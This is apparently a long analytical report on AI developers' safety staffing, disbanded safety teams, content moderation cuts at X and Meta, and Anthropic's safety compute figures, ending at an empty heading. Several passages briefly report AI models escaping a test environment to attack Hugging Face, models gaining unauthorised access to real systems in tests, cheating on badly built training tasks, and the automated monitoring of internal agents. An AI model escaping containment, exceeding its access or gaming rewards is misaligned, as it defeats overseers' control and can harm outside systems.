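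The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI closed in early 2026, had a misleading name. The company created it in September 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained this mission to employees and the public, which is closer to internal communications than to alignment research. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* still includes it among the long-term risk teams that OpenAI has dismantled, which makes the decline in research look larger than it was.

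Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI attributed the change to the routine reorganisation of a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work in new roles. It didn't disclose the roles, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

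### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team worked on nearer-term future risks. Its job was to find out whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

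An OpenAI spokesperson denied the *Financial Times* report, saying the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) first repeated the newspaper's account, then apologised and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin added OpenAI's denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

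Both sides agree that different people now lead on biological risk and on cyber risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This could matter if a new model is slightly better than the last at both designing pathogens and breaking into laboratory networks. A biologist and a security specialist might each find the increase in their own area tolerable, while someone who looked at both results might worry about a user who combined the two. Constantin's original article warned that no single team saw all the risks together any more, and OpenAI has in effect replied that Jain does.

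The change may also be less recent than the headlines suggested. In April 2025, after an earlier head of Preparedness moved to a different job, an OpenAI spokesperson said the work was spread across several teams. Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026, is staying at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

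Other senior safety staff left that summer. The *Financial Times* named the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, and the safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, as well as Achiam. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, also lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among the recent departures, so the safety exits may simply reflect instability across the company.

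### How to tell whether the work continued

OpenAI's usual explanation is that other teams have taken over the work. For Superalignment this is at least partly true. Even Kokotajlo, by then a critic of the company, said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. It is unclear how much of the work survived, because a "reassigned" researcher might be continuing the same project under a new manager or might now be improving a product instead.

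OpenAI could settle this fairly easily by publishing how many of the 25 people on the Superalignment team in May 2024 still spent most of their time on alignment a year later, and how much computing power their projects received before and after the move. Outsiders could also follow individual projects, such as the experiments the team published in December 2023, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. If the same people kept publishing follow-up work at OpenAI, the project probably survived the team's closure, but if they published it at Anthropic, OpenAI had lost the project.

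OpenAI's Preparedness team should be judged differently, because it mainly produces decisions rather than papers. Useful evidence would include whether OpenAI still publishes risk assessments with each major model, how long testers have to evaluate it, and whether the head of the team can delay a launch. Staff can lose influence even if they still work on the same subject, as may have happened to the ethicists whom Microsoft moved into product teams.

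### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's safety work into safeguards, alignment, policy and security, which protects the models from theft and sabotage. The company's safeguards staff work on both present and future harms, so growth in safeguards can't easily be attributed to either.

Safety teams inside AI developers seem to be growing. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models for purposes ranging from nuclear weapons to financial fraud. That entry is an AI-generated summary, and the advertised jobs may not have been filled. An earlier recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, advertised for machine learning specialists to help prevent catastrophic misuse and mentioned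 other vacancies in Safeguards. Neither notice includes the number of people who had left.

The head of Anthropic's safeguards research resigned in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. A resignation like this may reveal a lot about the person's view of the company, but it is weak evidence about the team's budget, because a team can lose its leader and still be hiring.

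Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Among other things, the engineers and researchers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

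This work protected customers' data from theft and made it harder for criminals, or for an AI model itself, to misuse a powerful system. It helped with the aims of both trust and safety and alignment research, though it belonged to neither. The transfer was temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic published this account on 31 August, a month after admitting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, so it had a motive to show itself in a good light. But the account does date the transfer to before those incidents.

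Anthropic adds that the security effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. The company doesn't say which projects were affected, so security work may have briefly displaced some alignment research.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, and a badly built task can teach the model to cheat. Software flagged suspect tasks for people to review, but the company was producing tasks faster than the reviewers could handle them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

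Some of the work on keeping future AI under control now resembles content moderation. Automated systems flag cases, the queue grows, and human reviewers make hurried decisions. As with moderation, the running cost rises with volume. When the reviewers fell behind, Anthropic slowed model development to let them catch up.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Musk controls both xAI and X, which has cut many of its moderators. The limited evidence suggests that xAI did not build up a large long-term safety team over the same years, so the two companies do not seem to give critics a strong example of one owner favouring future risks. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, who now runs an AI safety think tank, sued the company, claiming that it had illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*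 (2026). His claim is an allegation, and it does not show how many safety staff xAI employs.

None of the reporting on OpenAI's closures describes a comparable closure at Google DeepMind. That is weak evidence that DeepMind's safety teams have been stable, because a team that shrinks slowly as people leave doesn't make headlines either.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds its generative AI products. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work. Meta had similarly broken up its Responsible Innovation team a year earlier. In both cases the people who studied social harms went to product groups, and no long-term safety team is known to have gained from the change.

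### The teams compared

| Team | Purpose | Dates | Fate | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI trust and safety division | Preventing abuse of its products | Until late 2023 | OpenAI replaced it with three teams | Described the new teams' duties |
| OpenAI Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Closed; about 25 staff got other jobs | Other teams do some of the research |
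| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Preparing for AGI | Until October 2024 | Closed | Other teams do some of the research |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | Closed; seven staff moved | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks of new models | From 2023 | Disputed; its head changed roles in summer 2026 | The team still exists |
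| Anthropic Safeguards | Preventing misuse of Claude | Current | Hiring; research lead left in February 2026 | More capable models need more protection |
| Anthropic's transferred engineers | Security, reliability and privacy | April to early summer 2026 | Most teams went back to product work | Exposure was growing faster than defences |
| Meta Responsible AI | Reducing social harms of AI | Until November 2023 | Most staff moved to generative AI products | Staff would still support responsible AI |

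Most of these cases are reorganisations whose effects outsiders can't judge, because the companies announce a team's name and purpose but rarely say what its former members do next. The effects at OpenAI in 2024 are clearer, since its long-term safety staff lost colleagues, computing power and their main team. OpenAI's reorganisation in late 2023 comes closest to a shift between work on present harms and work on future risks, with one gaining at the other's expense, but even then the side that supposedly gained was struggling to get the chips it had been promised.

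## Have the cuts left users less safe?

A company can cut moderators without its users coming to more harm if software takes over the work or if the moderators weren't preventing much harm. To find out whether a cut left users less safe, a researcher needs to measure harm before and after it, using the same definition. The researcher also has to separate the effect of losing staff from the effects of the company's other changes, which is difficult because companies that cut staff have often loosened their rules, restored banned accounts and installed new software at about the same time.

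Comparing languages on X could in principle help show whether the cuts left users less safe, because X lost its moderators for four EU languages. Its rules presumably stayed the same in every language, so if abuse had risen more in those four than in the languages X still covered, the missing moderators would be the likely cause of the difference. But the main study of hate speech on X covers only English.

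Moderation can fail by leaving abuse online or by removing posts and accounts that broke no rule. Research on X mostly measures the first failure, while the complaints about Meta in 2026 are mostly about the second.

### Hate speech on X

In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) collected tweets containing any of 49 hateful words from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They used Perspective, a Google tool that scores toxicity, to discard tweets that probably weren't hateful. They also followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November. Their rate of hate speech quadrupled immediately after Musk bought the company, but the group was small, chosen for having posted hate, and followed for only two months. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), which tracks 32 ethnic slurs, also covers only a month on either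 side of the sale.

In the main study, *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues used nearly the same method but covered a longer period, ending on 9 June 2023, when Musk stepped down as chief executive. To check the filter, they read 100 of the posts that passed it and judged 91 harmful. They also sampled posts containing common words such as "thing", to see whether people were just posting more in general.

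| Weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts containing hate speech | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with the main transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Posts with the main racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with the main homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Posts in the comparison sample | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
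| Likes in the comparison sample | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

(These percentages follow from the weekly averages. The paper rounds some of them differently, and it puts the last one at 24%.)

Hateful posts increased by about half while posting in general rose by 8%, so the increase wasn't just a result of a busier platform. X had said it would allow more hateful posts but show them to fewer people. Researchers had no data on views from before the sale, so they used likes as a rough substitute. The average hateful post received 2.4 likes before the sale and 2.7 after it, which gives no sign that X was showing such posts to fewer people.

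It is harder to show that the layoffs caused the increase. Hate speech started rising just before the sale, when the moderators still had their jobs, and Hickey and colleagues suggest that users were anticipating the looser enforcement Musk had promised. The US midterm elections came soon after the sale. X also reinstated several influential accounts that Twitter had suspended for promoting hate.

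The transphobic slur increased far more than the others, even after the researchers excluded the worst week for each. In April 2023, X removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, and people boycotted Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Those events explain the difference better than a shortage of moderators does, because moderators presumably dealt with all three slurs. The layoffs may still have helped keep hate speech high for months, but Hickey and colleagues don't claim to have shown this.

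The evidence on fake accounts is weaker. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that used identical strings of hashtags, reposted the same material or were active at nearly the same times. These accounts posted about as much after the sale as before. The researchers also used a tool that estimates how automated an account looks, and 100 random accounts from after the sale scored higher than 100 from before it. When they chose accounts through random posts instead, which gives more weight to busy accounts, the difference was not statistically significant. The average score could also have risen because real people left. By mid-2023 Musk had not visibly kept his promise to defeat the spam bots, but it isn't clear that the problem had grown.

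### How much the moderators were preventing

Counting slurs picks up only the most blatant hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a preprint by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), estimates that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, using Twitter's own definition. The estimate is based on trained native speakers' labels for 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about five weeks before the sale. The slur studies found two or three thousand a week in English. The extra languages can't plausibly account for so large a gap, so the slur studies could have missed a rise or fall in most of the platform's hate speech.

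Five months after that day, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed scams and adult content much more often than ordinary tweets, but it had removed hateful tweets at nearly the same rate as ordinary ones. It removed tweets that called for violence about as often as other hateful tweets. The five months include the sale and the layoffs, so these figures reflect moderation both before and after them. But an earlier study of English tweets from 2020 found that Twitter had removed only 3.6% of hateful ones after a month. Enforcement was probably weak before the layoffs, which would have limited how much protection users could lose through the cuts.

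Moderators may still make a difference. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working through a queue that AI had ranked by how hateful and how popular each tweet was. With the numbers of moderators the platform had reported, they prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost roughly 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. If the simulation is about right, more moderators would have protected users considerably better, at a price the company could afford. But no one has checked it against what happened when a company hired or dismissed moderators.

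All of these studies stop before X's moderator count fell by more than half between late 2023 and late 2025. Regulators have provided some evidence since then. X now sends the UK regulator a quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist material, according to Ofcom (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X was handling such reports faster by October 2026, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed illegal content. X apparently became faster with far fewer moderators than in 2023, perhaps because a regulator was watching, but quick decisions can still be wrong.

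### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. The new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta said the systems were better at spotting scams, people impersonating celebrities and adult sexual solicitation, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the rollout would take a few years.

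Meta also said it would let AI take the lead only where the technology consistently beat existing methods in every test, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). People would still write the rules and make the hardest decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

The change had started earlier. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that language models had already replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper said Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its reason was quality, not cost.

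In November several employees told the *Guardian* anonymously that "skeleton teams" now moderated the platforms and that Meta had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Those fractions apply to particular teams and don't show how many moderators Meta lost overall. The employees also said that the AI misread context, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up, and that users then struggled to reach anyone who could reverse the decision.

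Numbers from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, seem to support the employees. The group recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025. It recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, and Infobae reports that 514 of those were on Meta's platforms and the rest on other companies'. Some news reports attribute all 657 to Meta, but even 514 in six months is nearly five times the 2025 rate.

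Meta replied that in its tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more real violations. It also rejected claims of political bias and said users could appeal.

### Why Meta and its employees could both be right

Meta gave an error rate, while Repro Uncensored counted incidents, and incidents can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose human reviewers make 100,000 decisions a month and get 10% of them wrong, which is 10,000 mistakes. An AI system with a 13% lower error rate would get 8.7% wrong, but if it were cheap enough to make 300,000 decisions a month, it would make 26,100 mistakes. More than twice as many users would then suffer a wrong decision. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the number of decisions has grown like this.

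An average also doesn't show which users are affected by the mistakes. The system might do very well on English scams and badly on Turkish politics, and still have a better average. Meta hasn't published which languages it tested or what it counted as a mistake. The Decoder also reports that the models were trained on human reviewers' past decisions, and that Meta recently told staff to replace Google's model with one of its own. Test results for one model are weak evidence of how well the other performs.

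The incident count also has gaps, since it includes only cases that one organisation could document. It doesn't establish that each removal was a mistake or that AI made the decision. An organisation will also receive more complaints as it becomes better known. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts* describes the 210 incidents as removals and severe restrictions affecting groups that work on subjects such as abortion access and queer rights, up from 81 the year before. A large wave of them began in October 2025, months before the March announcement, so the start of the new policy doesn't clearly separate a better period from a worse one.

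Meta's regular statistics don't settle the question either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. But users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The percentage also looks small however well or badly reviewers do, because nearly all content is never in danger of removal. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a short time in late 2025, which supports the employees' point that software can repeat one fault across many accounts.

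The same report has an example of unstable definitions. Meta's estimate of how much nudity Instagram users see rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributed to changes in how reviewers label the samples. Meta will use AI to help make these estimates from the next report on, so comparisons of estimates from before and after the 2026 rollout will reflect changes in both measurement and moderation.

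Meta also changed its rules in January 2025, telling its automated systems to look only for serious violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and to wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. If harassment on Facebook increased after that, Meta's decision to stop looking for it is at least as likely a cause as the loss of staff. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) relays a claim that threats against US lawmakers increased after Meta eased its moderation, but that claim concerns the rule change more than the later layoffs.

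The best outside check on individual decisions comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between platforms and users in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. Where reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People mostly appeal when they think they have been wronged, and the cases involve several companies, so this figure isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole, but it suggests that platforms leave many mistakes uncorrected until an outsider reviews them.

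The staff cuts may have mattered most in appeals. Repro Uncensored found a documented response in only 98 of the 296 cases in which users said they had appealed, though some users may have received replies that they didn't pass on. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's content decisions, recommended in June 2026 that people review difficult appeals. An AI system that is slightly more accurate than a person could still leave users worse off if nobody is available to correct its mistakes.

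The comparison should also include moderators' own welfare. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that human moderators continually see the worst material and suffer trauma from it. Using software instead spares them this trauma, whatever the effect on users.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users of X can ask Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, for pictures. Around the start of 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets from the week after Christmas 2025 that mentioned Grok. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people presenting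 as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

This is good evidence that Grok was producing many sexualised pictures, but it doesn't show how many were illegal. A picture of someone in a swimsuit may be lawful if that person agreed to it, and the researchers relied on another AI model, Google's Gemini, to judge ages.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. By its October update, Ofcom had reached the decision stage but had not ruled that X broke the law. Before it can do so, it must send X a provisional decision and consider the company's response (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If Ofcom then finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

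Some of the duties under investigation concern product design, and others depend more on staff. X had to assess the risks before making a significant change to the service and take steps to keep users from seeing intimate images shared without consent. An image generator that blocked requests to undress strangers would prevent most of this harm before any moderator was involved. X also had to remove illegal images quickly once it knew about them, and a shortage of moderators could well have slowed their removal.

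Design therefore looks like the main cause, though staffing may be a reason the images stayed up. Even with more moderators, the company's software could produce images faster than they could review them. Trust and safety staff can prevent this kind of harm if they have a say before launch, but the number of moderators doesn't show whether they had one.

### Self-harm and delusion after chatbot conversations

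Families have sued AI developers over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, assuming the alleged facts were true, as judges do at that stage. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established that the chatbot caused the death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

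The New Republic describes other cases in which chatbots drew users into delusions or convinced them to follow fatally wrong medical advice, but it cites no court ruling or regulator's finding on them. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood". This is partly legal caution, but it also fairly describes the state of the research, especially on addictive use, where there is little evidence.

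In such cases, chat logs can show a court whether the model encouraged a plan or suggested a crisis line, but not what the person would have done otherwise. When a chatbot has a very large number of users, some will already be suicidal or psychotic before they open the app, and a few of them will die soon after using it even if it does them no harm. To estimate a chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or who used the same chatbot before and after a change in how it responds to distress.

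The effect of staffing is harder to see with chatbots than on a social network, because the conversations are private and a reviewer who reads one the next day may be too late. The model's behaviour matters more, and companies differ widely in how they design it. In a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, only two consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and only Anthropic's Claude actively tried to dissuade the user. The test concerned violence against others, but it indicates that design can change how a chatbot answers a dangerous request.

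Sometimes the cause is a company's written policy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have romantic and sexual conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation. Hiring more people to enforce a company's rules won't stop conversations that the rules permit. Staff cuts could still have contributed earlier, if the company had laid off or ignored people who would have objected to the policy. The public evidence on these cases doesn't show who reviewed the rules or what they advised.

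## How many people and how much computing power do AI developers give to safety?

AI developers publish very little about how many people they employ on safety or what the work costs. The closest available figures are both from 2026. In March, a Bloomberg columnist estimated that about 3.4% of the staff at four leading developers worked on safety. In September, Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July. Neither figure shows how a company divides its safety work between present harms and future risks, the division that critics object to.

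### One company, several answers

Alignment researchers' share of a company's safety staff depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a company employs 60 alignment researchers and 150 safeguards staff, and pays a contractor for 1,000 reviewers who read flagged conversations. Alignment researchers are 29% of the safety staff on the company's own payroll (60 of 210), but 5% if the contracted reviewers are included (60 of 1,210).

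The split is different when measured by pay instead of headcount. If an alignment researcher costs $1 million a year, a safeguards employee $400,000 and a contracted reviewer $30,000, then alignment and safeguards cost $60 million each and the reviewers $30 million, so alignment takes 40% of the pay. Alignment might also use most of the computing power, because its experiments involve training and running large models, while a reviewer needs little more than a laptop. In the table, alignment's assumed share of the safety compute is 70%.

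| What is counted | Alignment | Safeguards | Contracted reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees only | 29% | 71% | – |
| Employees and contractors | 5% | 12% | 83% |
| Pay | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Computing power | 70% | 30% | About 0% |

Someone who thinks the company neglects its present users could accurately cite the last row, and the company's spokesperson could accurately cite the second row.

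The shares can also change even if alignment's staff and budget stay the same. If the company ends the contracts of 500 reviewers, alignment's share of all safety workers rises from 5% to 8%. On a graph, this would look like a shift from present harms to future ones.

Safety's share of the whole company also depends on who is counted. If the company has 4,000 employees, the 210 who work on safety are about 5% of them. Including the 1,000 contracted reviewers in both numbers raises the share to 1,210 of 5,000, or 24%.

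Alignment staff aren't the only people who work on future harm. If 50 of the safeguards employees spend their time stopping users from making biological weapons, then 110 of the 210 employees work on catastrophic risks, or 52% rather than 29%. Outsiders couldn't tell this from the team names.

### Olson's headcount

Olson (2026) found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She called her count a rough estimate.

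Mentat points out that the tally has no disclosed counting method or definition of "safety". The 373 people could include alignment researchers, trust and safety staff, policy staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses), or only some of these groups. The count almost certainly leaves out contracted reviewers, since one large outsourcing contract could add more than 373 people.

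According to the summary, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and xAI has two or three. If the 373 includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The OpenAI figure matches the total reported from the court case between Musk and Altman. Some of the teams Zico Kolter listed in that case protect present users, so the OpenAI figure may well include their staff. If the other 170 are mostly researchers, the 373 combines two definitions of safety staff.

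If Olson had counted a month later and included the roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic had temporarily moved to security and related work, the four-company total would have risen to about 523 and the share to nearly 5%. By August, most of that increase would have disappeared.

The share also falls when a company's other departments grow faster. Three days after the column appeared, according to Mentat, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it kept 200 people on safety while doing so, their share of the staff would almost halve without anyone losing a job. Whether that is a problem depends on the work. A company has no obvious need for more alignment researchers when its sales team grows, but more customers usually mean more abuse to investigate, so keeping the number of safeguards staff flat would reduce the protection for each user.

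Even if Olson missed half of the safety staff, their true share would be only about 7%. Her estimate is therefore decent evidence that both kinds of safety work are small compared with everything else at these companies, but it doesn't show whether one has grown at the other's expense.

### What the developers were hiring for

Job advertisements are slightly more systematic, because anyone can count them. In early March 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the open job postings at the leading developers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

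| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, or 3% of its listed jobs. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, of which around 200 were in sales and 50 in research.

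The study has no separate category for safety. Alignment researchers probably fall under research and safeguards engineers under engineering, but the published categories don't confirm this. Safety's share of hiring could therefore be higher or lower than the 7% for research. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that job advertisements show the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. One listing may lead to ten hires or none. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or it may not exist yet.

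Job advertisements also leave out work that another company does for the developer. xAI had 27 openings for people to label training data, while the other developers mostly outsource this work or advertise it less openly. Google's existing sales force sells DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs. This also distorts headcounts like Olson's. Dividing the number of DeepMind's safety researchers by its total staff leaves out Google's salespeople, so the safety share looks larger than it would at a company that does its own selling. The count also leaves out YouTube's thousands of moderators, although they and DeepMind's researchers ultimately have the same employer.

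The most useful finding on crowding out is that sales, rather than alignment or content review, visibly took a larger share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's hiring in the year to March 2026. Safety hiring didn't necessarily fall in absolute terms, since both companies were expanding.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic is the only large developer known to have published the share of its computing power that goes to safety. It published the figure on 17 September 2026 as part of an effort to show how fast AI development is moving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how the company allocates its computing power. The company presents the third measure as a guide to the resources behind more capable models.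 The safety share is one result of this exercise, which was not meant to cover everything the company does for safety.

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work during a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next models*. The rest went to capability research, which aims to make models more powerful or useful. These figures exclude the computing power used to answer customers' questions.

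Plenty of research improves both safety and capability. Finding out why a model loses track of its instructions in a long task, for example, could make the model easier to control and easier to sell. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative. If such projects took another 5% of R&D compute, safety's share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 8.5% if the company counted half of that compute as safety, and 11% if it counted all of it. The accounts of the disclosure don't give the size of the overlap, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule makes much difference.

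A single week is also a small sample, and training runs could easily distort it. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute a week, of which 6 go to safety research and 60 to training one large model. If that run ends and the company uses those 60 units to serve customers for a week, R&D falls to 40 units and safety's share rises from 6% to 15%, even though safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should eventually show whether July was typical.

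Anthropic acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher who spends a month working out how to test whether a model is lying may use almost no computing power until the final experiment.

It is harder to establish whether the 6% includes safeguards for Claude's present users, because the press accounts don't list what Anthropic counted as "safety work." The figure would ordinarily exclude classifiers that screen customers' conversations, since they are a cost of serving customers, but it could include research to build a better classifier.

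Anthropic's safety roadmap defines safeguards as preventing dangerous use both through its products "and within Anthropic itself". In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and software screened every action before the agent could carry it out. If Anthropic charged that screening to R&D and called it safety, part of the 6% was a running cost rather than research.

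The 6% most likely covers safety research, and perhaps some internal monitoring, and leaves out much of the computing power that protects present users. Dividing it by an estimate of moderation spending would not give a sound ratio of spending on future risks to spending on present harms.

### The dispute over 12%

News organisations disagree about what the second number Anthropic published, 12%, measures. Most reports, including Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, say that safety took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI carries out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead presents 12% as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind.

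The majority is probably right. Soni and Business Today both report that Anthropic described its figures, in the plural, as conservative. The rule about work that serves both purposes can make a safety share conservative, but it couldn't affect an estimate of how much research AI performs.

Bloomberg's report also differs in calling the work "safety monitoring". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to this monitoring, depending on the type of research. Monitoring means watching what AI systems do, which is much narrower than safety work and would exclude most alignment research. Anthropic published its data on monitoring agents alongside the compute shares, which may explain the mix-up. The phrase "computing resources" could also mislead readers, because the percentages apply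 only to research compute, not to everything the company runs.

If the majority reading is correct, the two numbers together yield a bit more information than either does alone. Let AI-driven research use a fraction *a* of all R&D compute. Safety work within it then uses 0.12 × *a*, which can't exceed the 0.06 that safety uses overall. So *a* is at most one half, give or take the rounding. Safety's share of the remaining research, where people do more of the work, is

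(0.06 − 0.12*a*) / (1 − *a*).

If AI-driven research used a fifth of the compute, safety's share of the remaining research compute would be 0.036 / 0.8, or 4.5%. Whatever fraction AI-driven research actually used, that share must be below 6%.

Safety's higher share of AI-driven research may reflect how Anthropic classifies its work, and doesn't necessarily mean that its agents care more about safety than its employees do or that the company steers them towards it. The largest training runs are capability work and use an enormous amount of compute. If Anthropic classes those runs as led by people, they would lower safety's share of everything outside AI-driven research. Monitoring might also raise safety's share of AI-driven research, if the company counted it there.

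A headcount captures little of that monitoring. Each week, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person, according to Mint. A few employees could read that many. Computers did all the checking behind those cases, which covered more than a billion decisions in August.

### What Anthropic told its investors

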